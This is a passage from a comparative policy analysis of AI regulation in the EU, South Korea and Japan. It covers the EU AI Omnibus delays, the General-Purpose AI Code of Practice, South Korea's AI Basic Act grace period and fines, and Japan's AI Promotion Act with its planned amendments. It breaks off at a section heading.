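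Machinery makers got most of what they wanted. The AI Act's high-risk requirements no longer apply to them directly. Instead, the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE had wanted a similar arrangement for medical devices, but those stay under the AI Act for now. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where an existing product law already gives equal protection, and it can then limit the overlapping duties.

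The new ban was not in the Commission's proposal. Agence Europe links it to a scandal over Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. A provider breaks the ban by selling a system made for such images, or by selling one that users can foreseeably use to produce them without much technical effort if the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. The ban also applies to people who use a system for that purpose. Like British ministers, EU legislators quickly tightened the rules on a harm that people could already see.

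The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gained powers too. It alone now supervises AI products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with exceptions for areas such as policing and banking. It also oversees AI that is part of the largest online platforms and search engines. Its officials may inspect these companies' premises, demand access to their systems and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until a company complies.

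### The Code of Practice

The duties on general-purpose models are also written in general terms, but for these the Commission had detailed guidance ready in time. It published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025, three weeks before the duties began. Independent experts wrote the code after consulting companies, researchers and campaign groups.

Two chapters, on transparency and copyright, apply to all providers of general-purpose models. The third, on safety and security, applies only to providers whose models carry systemic risk. These providers commit to deciding in advance how much risk is acceptable, assessing each model before release and reporting the results to the AI Office. They must always consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation of people. Much of this resembles what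 companies promised in Seoul, but an authority can now check whether they do it.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies must meet the Act's duties either way. A company that signs can use the Code to show how it complies. One that refuses has to show this in some other way, and the AI Office is likely to ask it more questions.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that had signed the Code by early August 2025. Mistral signed weeks after its chief executive had asked for the pause. Meta declined, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and called the copyright provisions an overreach. No major Chinese developer appeared on the Commission's first list of signatories.

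The AI Omnibus slightly weakened the Commission's position here. The original Act let the Commission approve a code by a formal legal act and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. The legislators removed that power as unnecessary, since codes have only limited legal effect. The Commission thus lost a possible way to apply the Code to companies that had not signed it, though it is unclear whether that would have worked.

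### Two companies on 3 August 2026

Suppose that on 3 August 2026 a small firm launches a program that ranks job applicants, and a large developer releases a frontier model that took more than 10^25 operations to train. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software as an example of high-risk AI.

| Product | Owed without the AI Omnibus | Owed with it |
|---|---|---|
| New hiring program | The full high-risk duties, including risk management, data checks, human oversight, record-keeping, a check of conformity and registration | None of these until 2 December 2027 |
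| Hiring program on sale since 2025, with the same design | None of the high-risk duties | The same |
| New frontier model | Documentation, a copyright policy, a summary of training data, risk testing and reduction, protection from theft, reports of serious incidents | The same |
| The developer's image generator, on sale since 2025 | Machine-readable marking of its images | Marking from 2 December 2026 |

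The AI Omnibus gives a frontier developer only four extra months to mark the output of an older product. The Commission can fine the developer for neglecting its duties on a new model, as it could have without the Omnibus.

The hiring firm gains much more than a 16-month delay. The high-risk duties do not apply to a system already on the market when they start, unless the provider later changes its design significantly. This exemption was in the original Act, but the later start date extends it to 16 more months of new products. If the firm launches its program in August 2026 and never significantly changes its design, the program will remain exempt after the duties start in December 2027. Software changes often, so the exemption may not last long, but authorities and companies may well disagree about which changes are significant.

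Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design never changes. The original Act already contained this deadline, though Cooley lists it as new.

In the meantime, discrimination and data-protection law still give the applicant some protection, and the firm may not use AI to read candidates' emotions in the workplace. But the firm does not have to test its training data for bias or give the employer a way to oversee the ranking. An applicant who suspects unfair treatment will therefore find it harder to get evidence, which the withdrawn liability directive might have helped with.

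### The EU on the five questions

No duty on frontier AI models disappeared, none of the dates for those duties moved, and the European Commission's power to impose fines took effect on schedule. The AI Office gained new tasks, which the Commission estimated would need 53 full-time posts, 15 of which it could fill by moving existing employees. Whether it fills the other 38 posts will matter more to developers than the wording of the new powers.

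For other AI, the EU reduced some duties and pushed back the most important dates. It also weakened penalties slightly. The maximum fine for a company just above the size limit for small businesses used to be the higher of a fixed sum and a share of turnover, and is now the lower of the two. The new ban and Parliament and the Council's decision to keep the public registration duty count in the EU's favour.

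The EU also dropped a law it had promised, the liability directive, which would have covered harm from both kinds of AI.

### Unready standards or a political retreat?

Officials gave two main reasons for postponing the high-risk duties: the standards and other guidance were late, and so were the national authorities meant to enforce the Act. In the law's preamble, the European Parliament and Council wrote that these delays threatened to raise companies' costs so much that the original date was no longer justified.

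The lack of standards was by itself a reasonable case for some delay to the Annex III duties. Without them, the small hiring firm would have had to pay lawyers to guess what an "appropriate" level of accuracy meant, and might have had to redo the work when the standards appeared.

The missing authorities are a weaker excuse. National governments were responsible for appointing them, then voted in the Council for a delay partly because they had not done so. The preamble also mentions delays in setting up the outside bodies that check whether AI systems comply. But among the systems in Annex III, only biometric ones, such as face recognition, may need an outside check. Providers of the others, such as hiring software, assess their own products.

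Unfinished standards cannot explain the whole law either. The law also softened the duty to train staff and narrowed the definition of a safety component, and the lack of standards was not a reason for either change. It was also a weaker reason to delay the Annex I duties, which were not due to apply until August 2027. When the Commission made its proposal, the standards bodies still had more than 20 months to finish.

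Politicians also said openly that they wanted to make Europe more competitive. The Commission's statement on the May deal, *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation*, describes the law as part of an effort to strengthen European competitiveness. In the Council's announcement of its final vote, Marilena Raouna, the Cypriot deputy minister for European affairs, called it a "decisive step towards a more competitive European Union". According to the announcement, the effort began in October 2024, when EU leaders asked for action on Draghi's report. In November 2024 they called for a "simplification revolution", and the Commission has since proposed ten packages of the same kind, on subjects from farming to chemicals. AI was therefore one of many areas in which the EU loosened its rules.

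But any retreat was selective. The company chiefs had also asked for a pause in the duties on general-purpose models, but they did not get one. The relief went mainly to companies that sell or use AI in hiring, credit and machinery, as one would expect from a government worried about costs at home.

The two explanations are compatible. The standards were late, which made some delay reasonable and gave cautious MEPs a reason to support it. The competitiveness campaign explains why legislators also eased other duties in the same law. The choice of the latest possible dates is harder to interpret, because it gave companies certainty as well as more time.

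The fixed dates also leave the original problem unsolved, because the duties will now start whether or not the standards are finished. In the summer of 2026, the Commission was still consulting on guidelines about which systems count as high-risk and expected to finish them by the end of the year, according to iubenda's *Parliament adopts the AI Omnibus* (2026). Its guidance on how providers should monitor high-risk systems after sale is not due until 2 September 2027, three months before the Annex III duties begin. If that guidance or the standards are late, companies can ask for another delay on the same grounds.

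## South Korea: a general AI law with its penalties held back

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on schedule on 22 January 2026, but the Ministry of Science and ICT, which enforces it, held back the fines for at least a year. The EU, by contrast, postponed its high-risk duties and largely kept its fines. The Korean ministry also interpreted the law so narrowly that, by its own account, two of the main sets of duties did not yet apply to anyone.

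### What the Act requires

Parliament combined 19 bills in the Act, according to the OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and much of the result is industrial policy, such as support for research, start-ups and data centres. Kim Kyeong-man, head of AI policy at the Ministry of Science and ICT, told reporters that over 80% of the articles promote the AI industry (ZDNet Korea, *정부 "AI기본법, 위험 대비 제도일 뿐…과도 규제 아냐"*, 2026). That count is generous, since only 17 of the amended Act's 46 articles are in the chapter on AI technology and industry (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2026). Reaching 80% means also counting the definitions, the ethics principles and most of the other articles that impose nothing on companies.

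Six articles of the law set out the duties on companies. The table is based on Cooley, the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* (US government guidance for American exporters) and ZDNet Korea's *정부, AI기본법 시행 임박…"AI 산업 진흥·신뢰 우선* (2026).

| Duty | Who has it | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Companies offering generative or high-impact AI | Tell users in advance that the product uses AI; label what generative AI produces |
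| High-impact AI | Companies using AI in one of ten areas, including energy, health care, hiring, lending and public services, where it could seriously affect life, safety or basic rights | Explain results, protect users, provide human oversight, keep records, and try to assess the effect on rights |
| Safety of "high-performance" AI | Developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations | Identify and reduce risks throughout the model's life, and report to the ministry |
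| Domestic representative | Foreign companies without a Korean office that had total revenue of 1 trillion won, AI revenue of 10 billion won, or a million daily Korean users | Appoint someone in Korea to answer to the authorities |

Labelling depends on where the content goes. If a chatbot only shows a picture on screen, a logo or notice in the service is enough, but if the user can download the picture, the file itself needs a label. For an ordinary picture, this label can be invisible data that only a machine reads, while a realistic deepfake needs one that people will notice. Cho (2026), in *Could you be fined for AI content?*, explained that the duty to label falls on the company running the service, not on someone who merely posts the picture. Cho also reported that officials expected the rule on representatives to affect only a handful of companies, such as Google and OpenAI.

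The enforcement decree, in which the ministry fills in the details of the Act, sets the computing threshold at a total of 10^26 training operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Some accounts wrongly describe the figure as operations per second. A model that reaches the threshold qualifies only if it also uses the most advanced technology and is likely to affect basic rights widely and seriously.

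### From passage to force

The Act was lenient from the start. The two main parties agreed on it after more than four years of debate, and the maximum fine was low before anyone announced a grace period. Vice-minister Ryu Je-myung later said the parties had intended only the minimum necessary safeguards, according to ZDNet Korea's *글로벌진출 위해 AI신뢰 갖춰야...정부, 기업 지원하겠다* (2026). President Lee Jae Myung's government, which took office in June 2025, therefore did not have to weaken a strict law.

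The government had considerable freedom in how to apply the AI law it inherited. On 8 September 2025 it launched a national committee on AI strategy, with the goal of making South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. The committee's plan, *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (국가인공지능전략위원회, 2026), has twelve fields of work. One is "AI regulatory innovation", and none has "safety" in its title.

The ministry published its first draft of the decree on the same day, more than two months after its own deadline, according to Lee (2026) in *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*, written for the Stimson Center, an American think tank. The ministry could have added new areas to the high-impact list but did not. It also excused companies that use someone else's AI from taking separate measures if the developer had already met its obligations. Because of these choices, the privacy lawyer Kyoungsic Min concluded in *South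 Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* that the government had made the Act's regulatory side "largely symbolic".

The top body in the original Act was the National Artificial Intelligence Committee (see also Ministry of Science and ICT, 2025). It was later renamed the National AI Strategy Committee, which Min took as further proof of a shift from oversight to growth. However, the committee was never the regulator. Cooley describes it as a "control tower" for national policy, chaired by the president. The new name is evidence of the government's priorities, but the change took no powers away from the ministry's enforcement staff.

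Companies still thought the law was coming too soon. One lawmaker proposed postponing it until January 2029, and Washington was pressing Seoul over its broader digital rules. On 12 November 2025 the ministry published a new draft of the decree, with a grace period of at least a year. Lee attributes the grace period partly to the request for more time and partly to the EU's own delays.

The ministry explained its narrowest interpretation only on 20 January 2026, two days before the Act took effect. Kim told reporters that AI is high-impact only if it works without human intervention. Software that recommends job candidates or helps a bank assess loans is exempt if a person makes the final decision. The only example he gave of AI likely to qualify was a self-driving vehicle of "level 4" or above, which needs no human driver in the conditions it is designed for.

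Cooley's summary of the Act's definition doesn't include this condition, so the ministry seems to have added it. Human oversight is one of the duties for high-impact AI, yet a company can take its system out of that category by adding a human decision. The company then no longer has to explain results or keep records, even if the recruiter approves every ranking without reading it. In the EU, the same hiring program will normally count as high-risk from December 2027, whether or not a person makes the final decision.

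Kim also said that no AI model in the world met the conditions for the safety duties. This is hard to check because developers rarely publish how much computation they used. Ryu went further and described 10^26 operations as the level of a superintelligent AI that did not yet exist. That can't be right as a general rule, since the number measures training computation rather than what the model can do.

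Officials nevertheless presented the safety duties for frontier AI as a world first, according to The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, although the EU's duties had applied since August 2025. If the ministry was right about both categories, labelling was the only duty that mattered to most companies in early 2026. The ministry said the Act covered about 1,800 of the country's roughly 2,500 AI companies, according to SBS's *AI 기본법 시행 앞두고…정부 "규제보다 진흥*.

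### What the grace period suspends

Accounts differ on how long the grace period lasts and what it covers. Cooley describes one year without fines, while Min described a "multi-year" period that also applies only to fines. The Korea Herald reported that the ministry would not carry out investigations during the period either, and might extend it.

The ministry's announcement of 21 January 2026, as ZDNet Korea reported it, resolves most of this. The period lasts at least one year and has no fixed end. During it, the ministry will hold back both fines and "fact-finding investigations", in which officials check whether a company is obeying the law, except in cases such as deaths and serious violations of human rights. The International Trade Administration gives the same account. Min was writing about the September draft, before the ministry had decided how long the period would last, and Cooley's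 version leaves out the investigations.

Suspending investigations matters more than suspending fines. If the ministry had held back only the fines, its officials could have spent 2026 checking which companies were labelling their content and telling the others to start. Instead, they will mostly hear from companies that contact the ministry's help desk, which offers confidential and even anonymous advice. The government may therefore not know at the end of the year how many companies complied.

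The exceptions are also of limited use because they depend on serious harm. The ministry could act after a death, but probably not against a company that leaves its deepfakes unlabelled, unless someone could show a grave violation of rights.

### How much is 30 million won?

The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000. Cooley lists three grounds for it: failing to tell users about AI, failing to appoint a representative, and disobeying an order or refusing an inspection. According to The Korea Herald, the ministry would fine only companies that ignored an order. Both accounts could be true if the ministry plans to warn companies first even where the law allows an immediate fine. Going by Cooley's list, a developer with no plan for managing its model's risks could be fined only after disobeying an order.

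Consider a foreign company with annual revenue of 1 trillion won, just enough to need a representative:

- In South Korea the largest fine is 30 million won. Divided by 1 trillion won, that is 0.00003, or 0.003% of its revenue. The company earns that much in about 16 minutes.
- In the EU, a provider of a general-purpose model can face a fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Here 3% is 30 billion won, or roughly €17 million, so that is the ceiling.

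The maximum European fine is a thousand times higher than the Korean one. For a company with ten times the revenue, it is ten thousand times higher, because the European maximum grows with revenue and the Korean one does not. Lee compares the Korean maximum with €35 million, but that figure applies to banned practices.

A fixed maximum fine is hardest on small companies. For a Korean start-up with sales of 1 billion won, the maximum of 30 million won is 3% of revenue, the same share that a large developer risks in the EU. A large foreign company might find it cheaper to pay the fine than to hire a representative.

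The ministry can also order a company to suspend a service that threatens safety, which could cost the company far more than any fine. But a company that disobeyed would face the same maximum fine of 30 million won and, if foreign, might also have to appoint a representative.

South Korea's answers to the five questions are nearly the opposite of the EU's. It suspended penalties and investigations for all AI, including frontier AI, but it didn't repeal any duties, move any start dates or drop any promised laws. The Act also still provides for the country's AI Safety Institute. The high-impact duties arguably narrowed, though a future minister could interpret them more broadly without changing the Act.

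### An empty law, or a sensible first year?

Min calls the framework "largely an empty shell" and says it was built to protect companies from any real burden. He quotes ministry documents that describe the intended effect of the grace period as "identical to a regulatory moratorium". He expects effective regulation of AI to come from South Korea's data-protection law, which has an active enforcement agency.

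Civil society groups similarly complain that the Act lacks independent oversight and meaningful penalties, and they want tougher checks on biased algorithms and biometric surveillance, according to Jie (2026) in *Why South Korea is vying to be first to regulate AI*. South Korea's human rights commission warned that the unclear decree would probably leave loopholes, Lee reports.

Human rights lawyers also point out that the Act does little for people harmed by others' use of AI. Lee gives the example of Grok, which in January 2026 could turn ordinary photographs into sexual images. Under the Act, Grok's developer, xAI, would only have to label such images, and would risk a small fine if it did not.

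Officials reply that other laws deal with illegal content. A person who makes a sexual deepfake in order to distribute it can face five years in prison. Police pursue these cases, and recorded about 1,200 cyber sex crimes involving deepfakes in the year to October 2025, according to Cho's figures. But these laws mainly punish the person who makes the image, while the EU's new ban also applies to the company that supplies the tool.

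Some of the support for holding back penalties in the first year comes from business. Frederico Costa, who leads Amazon Web Services' policy on AI and data in the region, said South Korea was right to give companies guidance before enforcing the law (심, 2026). His employer sells AI services there and gains from light enforcement, but the EU's trouble with its late standards supports his point.

In a December 2025 survey of 101 South Korean AI start-ups by the Startup Alliance, an industry group, 98% had no system for complying with the law, and nearly half said they did not know its details (Mok, 2026, *South Korea May Regret Being First with New AI Law*). The alliance's co-head, Lim Jung-wook, asked, "Why do we have to be the first to do this?"

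Companies' main problem was uncertainty, which delaying fines does not remove. Jie reported that some had put off launching products because they could not tell which rules applied. A company can ask the ministry whether its system is high-impact, but the answer may take up to 60 days. Officials admitted the law was unfinished. Kim said parliament itself had compared the law's start to a bus setting off with its doors still open, and he promised to keep amending it.

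Critics who put growth first object to the rules themselves. In *통합적 접근의 명암*, a report for ITIF, 김 and 오마르 (2025) praised the Act's support for industry but argued that its computing threshold, labeling rules and high-impact category create paperwork without making companies more accountable. Lee reports that people who want stronger protection make nearly the same complaint, that the Act regulates procedures with little regard for whether the resulting systems are safe.

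The ministry used the year to publish guidelines on labelling, high-impact AI, impact assessments and the safety of advanced models. By late September 2026 its help desk had received 461 online queries, including 212 about transparency and 117 about high-impact AI, according to 조 (2026), in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*. The 117 queries are surprising if almost nothing qualifies as high-impact. Companies evidently did not feel safe relying on what Kim had told reporters.

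Under the guidelines, a company that labels content invisibly must still tell the user at least once, in text or speech, that AI made it, so the invisible label saves the company little work. Sun Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, told the same newspaper that people could disagree about what counts as a "significant" effect, and that the criteria should be set in binding law rather than a ministry notice.

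조 reported in *한경협 "사내 업무용 AI 규제 명확히 해야"…19개 개선 건의* that a federation of large companies sent the ministry 19 requests in October. The federation still wanted to know whether the Act covers AI that a company builds only for its own staff.

A first year of guidance was therefore reasonable for high-impact AI, where companies did not know what to do. It is harder to defend for labelling, because Ryu said that Korean companies were already labelling AI content or had the technology to do so. The ministry could have investigated missing labels from the start and given companies time to correct them. The ministry thought the frontier duties applied to no company, so suspending their enforcement did not reduce any company's costs.

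### The amendments and January 2027

Members of parliament soon tried to change the Act, introducing nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August 2026, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026). The table shows eight of them. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology laws, adds the exemption for cultural products in *Bill amending AI Basic Act including provisions on AI labelling exemptions* (2026). Its entry *Bill amending AI Basic Act including provisions on differentiated generative artificial intelligence* (2026) dates the bill dividing the labelling duty one day later.

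| Date in 2026 | Sponsor's party | Proposed change | Effect on duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 June | Democratic Party | Companies must limit in advance what AI agents may do, and manage the risks of connecting them to other systems | Stricter |
| 26 June | Democratic Party | Developers may use training data that is not personal data | Looser |
| 8 July | Democratic Party | No labels for simple editing, such as colour correction, or for some cultural products | Looser |
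| 21 July | Democratic Party | Public bodies must check the security of AI before using it | Stricter |
| 26 or 27 July | People Power Party | Developers add machine-readable labels, and service companies add visible ones | Divided differently |
| 3 August | People Power Party | The state may designate and supervise models that threaten national security or public safety | Stricter |
| Not given | Progressive Party | AI that assigns work or manages staff counts as high-impact | Stricter |
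| Not given | Not given | Children and teenagers count as a group needing protection from AI | More protection |

Both large parties proposed stricter rules, and the Democratic Party also proposed looser ones. The bill of 3 August is the most relevant to frontier AI. Its sponsors argued that powerful new models had made national security threats real and that the Act did not deal with them adequately. Only six months earlier, the ministry had said the safety duties were for models that did not yet exist.

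The amendments that advanced further did little to settle this argument. Since 21 July 2026, public bodies have had to give AI products priority consideration when making purchases, and the government has had to support people who struggle to use AI, according to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026). An October 2026 amendment requires public projects to use a national hub to share the training data they produce, according to *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과…데이터 연계·개방 의무화* (이, 2026).

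On 6 November the strategy committee adopted principles for future AI laws. Under these principles, ministries should normally amend the AI Basic Act or another existing law before proposing a new one, and act immediately once they have confirmed a danger to life or basic rights and a clear gap in the law. The committee counted 274 bills in four areas since this parliament began in 2024, including 102 about misuse of AI and only 15 about safety and trust, according to OhmyNews' *쏟아지는 AI 입법에... 정부, 일관된 '입법 틀' 마련*.

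The committee also set up a task force on superintelligence, which must propose ten additions to the national AI plan by June 2027, according to Segye Ilbo's *정부, AI 입법 기준 통일…초지능·사이버보안 등 7개 TF 가동*. This suggests the government no longer thought it could leave the problem of very advanced AI for later.

The grace period can end in January 2027 at the earliest. ZDNet Korea's *과기정통부, AI 기본법 손본다…제도개선 연구반 출범* (2026) reported that the ministry had asked about 40 experts from universities, industry and civil society to review the Act during 2026, and planned to publish its reforms in the second half of the year. In July, Lee still considered it unclear whether the ministry would extend the period. She recommended enforcing the Act in stages, with higher fines, instead of granting another general delay.

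Ryu promised in January 2026 that South Korea would avoid being the first country to apply a rule, and any extension can be judged against this. The promise now gives the ministry a reason to wait on high-impact AI, because the EU has postponed its equivalent duties until at least December 2027. It does not justify waiting on labelling, which Ryu said China had required since September 2025, or on the safety of frontier models, where the EU can already impose fines.

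## Japan: a promotion law without penalties

Japan had no binding AI rules in 2024 that it could later weaken, so it is hard to say whether it turned from safety to growth. In May 2025, three months after the Paris summit, it passed its first AI law, which includes no fines. Some observers see this as a retreat from stricter plans, and others think it wrote the existing policy into law. In November 2026 the government outlined amendments that would impose binding duties on providers of the most capable AI.

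### Was there anything to turn from?

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Japan's AI Promotion Act* describes a policy reversal, saying the government signalled a preference for strong regulation in early 2024. But CSIS's *Japan's Agile AI Governance in Action* calls Japan's position "consistent and stable", and White & Case's *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law* finds no major shift. Japan had long relied on non-binding guidelines, and it led the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced the G7's voluntary code of 2023.

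Some evidence supports the first account. In February 2024 a working group of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) drafted a law with binding duties for developers of the largest models. But the government never introduced the draft as a bill, and a white paper from the same year already set the goal of making Japan the world's "most AI-friendly country", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*.

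In July 2024 the Cabinet Office set up a study group on AI law, and the group published its interim report on 4 February 2025. According to White & Case, the group wanted to promote innovation while reducing risks. It recommended stronger central coordination, transparency, safety assessments and government surveys of serious incidents. Most of this went into the Act.

Any retreat by Japan was from an idea within the ruling party and happened largely in 2024. The interim report came out six days before the Paris summit opened, so Vance's speech there cannot explain it.

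### What the Act requires

The Diet, Japan's parliament, passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, and it was fully in force by 1 September. In its one-page outline, Japan's Cabinet Office justified a new law on the grounds that Japan was lagging in AI and many citizens were worried about the technology.

The principles of the *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), in Japanese Law Translation's official English text, are mostly about growth. Under them, Japan should keep the ability to develop AI, make its industry more competitive and promote AI from basic research to daily life. The government should also take a leading part in international cooperation, and it should ensure transparency because misuse of AI could lead to crime, leaks of personal data or copyright infringement. A strategy headquarters, chaired by the prime minister and including every cabinet minister,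 drafts a national plan for the cabinet to adopt.

Articles 7 and 16 matter most to companies. Under Article 7, businesses that develop, provide or use AI "must cooperate" with government measures. The Future of Privacy Forum and CSIS both interpret this as a duty to make an effort, despite the strict English wording, and a company that ignores it faces no penalty. Under Article 16, the government studies AI trends, analyses cases in which AI has infringed people's rights, and gives companies guidance or advice.

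The Act does not expressly empower the government to publish the names of offenders, though many descriptions of it include such a power. The Future of Privacy Forum attributes the idea to Japanese news reports that the government could probably name companies in serious cases. To do so, officials would have to rely on a phrase in Article 16 that lets them take "other necessary measures".

Companies can still face penalties under older laws on copyright, personal data and product safety. CSIS notes that a European authority can act when a company skips a required process, whereas Japanese enforcement depends on whether harm has occurred. Like Draghi's proposal to judge models after the fact, this approach works better for faulty products than for catastrophic risks.

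### Guidance and reputation in place of fines

Kyoko Yoshinaga of Keio University, who helped draft the government's AI guidelines for business, defended this approach in Transformer's *Japan's unusual approach to AI policy*. She said Japanese companies often follow non-binding official directives, and that major organisations usually help write the rules. In her view, starting with hard laws would have stopped cautious companies from innovating.

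The guidelines can also change quickly. In February 2026 two ministries proposed a revision covering AI agents, which carry out tasks autonomously. Under the proposal, operators should build in human decisions, such as a customer's consent before an AI system sells them something expensive, according to The Japan News' *AI Agents Should Consult Humans, Say New Rules from Japanese Govt* (2026).

Public pressure has worked at least once. In 2024 a student released an app that supposedly identified autism from photographs, and the backlash forced its removal, Transformer reported. But the case predates the Act, the student had far less money and influence than a large foreign developer, and the app's flaws were obvious.

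In late 2025, 17 publishing companies accused OpenAI of letting users of its video app Sora 2 generate anime characters based on their works, and warned of legal action. In April 2026, an LDP panel recommended that the government consider penalties, because officials could do little about operators who ignored requests for information or failed to deal with harmful outputs (reported in CoinGeek's *Japan weighs strict AI rules as copyright fears mount*).

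The government kept to guidance on copyright. In August 2026 an expert panel broadly approved a code asking AI companies to disclose their training data and how they collected it. A company may refuse if it publicly explains why, so the Jiji Press headline *Japan to Require AI Firms to Disclose Training Data* is misleading.

The strongest evidence against relying on cooperation comes from the government. In November 2026 a Cabinet Office working group wrote that some companies had not cooperated with investigations under Article 16. It did not identify the companies or the investigations, according to the news site 日本時事新聞 in *AI法見直しの骨子案* (2026), even though the risk to companies' reputations was supposed to take the place of fines.

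### The Basic Plan and the safety institute

On 23 December 2025, the cabinet adopted the first national plan under the Act, the Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025). In it, ministers repeated the aim of making Japan "the most AI-friendly country in the world" and admitted that people in Japan did not yet use AI much at home or at work. A government survey cited by Transformer found that 23.7% of Japanese companies planned to use AI proactively, against 39.2% in the US and 48.5% in China. The government saw the problem as urgent because Japan's workforce was shrinking.

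Jiji Press' *Japan Aims to Raise Public AI Use to 80 Pct* (2025) described a draft of the plan that set targets of 50% and eventually 80% of the public using AI, and sought about ¥1 trillion of private investment. The adopted version omits both the usage targets and the investment figure. When members of an expert panel asked for numerical targets, the government replied that it was too early, according to The Japan News' *Japanese Govt Plans to Double Staff Tasked with Checking AI Safety* (2025).

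The plan contains no spending total either. Sanae Takaichi, prime minister since October 2025, promised more than ¥1 trillion of government investment in AI measures (Jiji Press' *Takaichi Aims at Holding AI Summit in Japan*). The draft budget for the 2026 financial year allocated about half that, according to White & Case's breakdown, so her figure may cover several years or a wider range of projects.

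| Purpose | Draft AI budget, financial year 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Developing AI in Japan | ¥455.9 billion | 90.7% |
| Speeding up its use | ¥43.8 billion | 8.7% |
| Adapting society to AI | ¥1.9 billion | 0.4% |
| Governance | ¥1.1 billion | 0.2% |

Most of the development money, ¥387.3 billion, was for a model to run robots and other machines.

In the same plan, ministers promised to "immediately" double the staff of Japan's AI Safety Institute, even though the budget suggests a government with little interest in safety. Their benchmark was Britain's AISI, which had roughly 200 people. The Japan News reported that the Japanese institute had about 30, so doubling would bring it to around 60, less than a third of the British number.

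A government that wants faster adoption has reason to fund such an institute. Since 2021 Japan has revised 7,983 of 8,162 rules that hindered the use of digital technology, such as requirements that a person inspect something by eye. CSIS points out that the revisions let AI do such work without specifying how good the AI must be or who is liable if it fails. Companies may therefore hesitate to use AI until someone can show that it is safe enough. In July 2025 the institute made developing a method for evaluating safety one of its goals, with a focus on health care and robotics.

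Helping a hospital choose reliable software is different from testing whether a frontier model can break into a power grid, and the second kind of work became more prominent in 2026.

### From guidance towards orders

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic gave a limited group access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and write code to exploit them. Asia Today's *‘해킹하는 AI’ 등장 日 비상* (2026), relaying a Mainichi newspaper report, calls this the direct trigger for a change in Japanese policy.

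The cabinet adopted a second plan on 14 July, seven months after the first. In December ministers had mentioned cyberattacks in a general list of risks. *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) described AI agents that could find weaknesses, plan an attack, carry it out and adjust it on their own. Under Project YATA-Shield, the government would warn operators of critical infrastructure, strengthen protection first in fields such as finance, and use frontier AI to look for flaws in its own systems. The AI Safety Institute would evaluate frontier models for threats to national security. Ministers also promised to keep reviewing the AI Promotion Act, which was barely a year old.

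Japan still pursued growth. Its second plan repeats the "most AI-friendly country" slogan, and four days before that plan the Diet relaxed the privacy law so that companies could share personal data without consent for statistical work, including AI development. The same amendments let the privacy regulator impose financial surcharges directly for the first time. Mondaq's *Amendments To The Act On The Protection Of Personal Information Promulgated* lists strict conditions for these surcharges, including that the violation caused significant harm, that it affected more than 1,000 people and that the company took money for it.

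On 9 November, Takaichi told an online meeting hosted by France that loss of control of AI, not just cyberattacks, was a new security challenge. But Japan did not join the meeting's closing document on AI safety measures. The chief cabinet secretary said it was too early to commit to a particular approach, according to ASCII.jp's *高市首相、フロンティアAIの「制御の喪失」リスクに言及*.

The Japanese government was already working on an amended AI law at home, and it presented the outline on 27 November. The table combines two accounts. 日本時事新聞 covers the working group's version from nine days earlier, and Infobae's *Japón prepara multas para las empresas de IA* (2026) covers the outline, drawing on Japanese and other press reports.

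| | AI Promotion Act, 2025 | Outline of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Any business that develops, provides or uses AI | Providers of highly capable AI services with enough users in Japan to pose a risk, including foreign providers |
| Safety | Voluntary guidelines | A duty to prevent misuse for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive attacks |
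| Serious incidents | No duty to report | A duty to report serious harm or a concrete risk of it |
| Government requests for information | No penalty for refusing | A penalty for refusing |
| Unsafe conduct | Guidance and advice | A recommendation, then an order, then a penalty for disobeying the order |

The duties also address AI that behaves in ways its provider did not expect, according to Sina's *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026), which relayed a report from the Kyodo news agency. Officials have not decided how capable a model must be for the duties to apply, though training computation is one possible measure.

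If a developer's model gave users instructions for making a pathogen, officials could demand information and recommend a fix. If the company ignored the recommendation without a valid reason, they could issue an order, and they could punish the company only if it disobeyed that order. The Nikkei newspaper put the maximum fine at ¥100 million (about $627,000), but the official outline gives no figure. That fine would be about thirty times the South Korean maximum but still trivial for a large American developer. Neither Nikkei nor the outline mentions a power to block a release in advance.

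Companies disagreed about how far regulation should go. At a hearing on 11 November, Anthropic's Japanese branch said voluntary efforts were not enough and supported binding rules for frontier developers. Google asked the government to avoid duties that apply before release. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer owned by SoftBank, mainly wanted the rules to cover its foreign competitors too, because it worried that they would otherwise burden only the companies that took precautions in Japan.

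The working group insisted that the basic policy of promoting AI did not need to change, and that regulating AI development and use as such would be inappropriate. Existing laws and guidelines would still cover most risks. The group wanted new law only for those they could not handle, which is close to what the allies had promised to work on at Bletchley.

### Japan on the five questions

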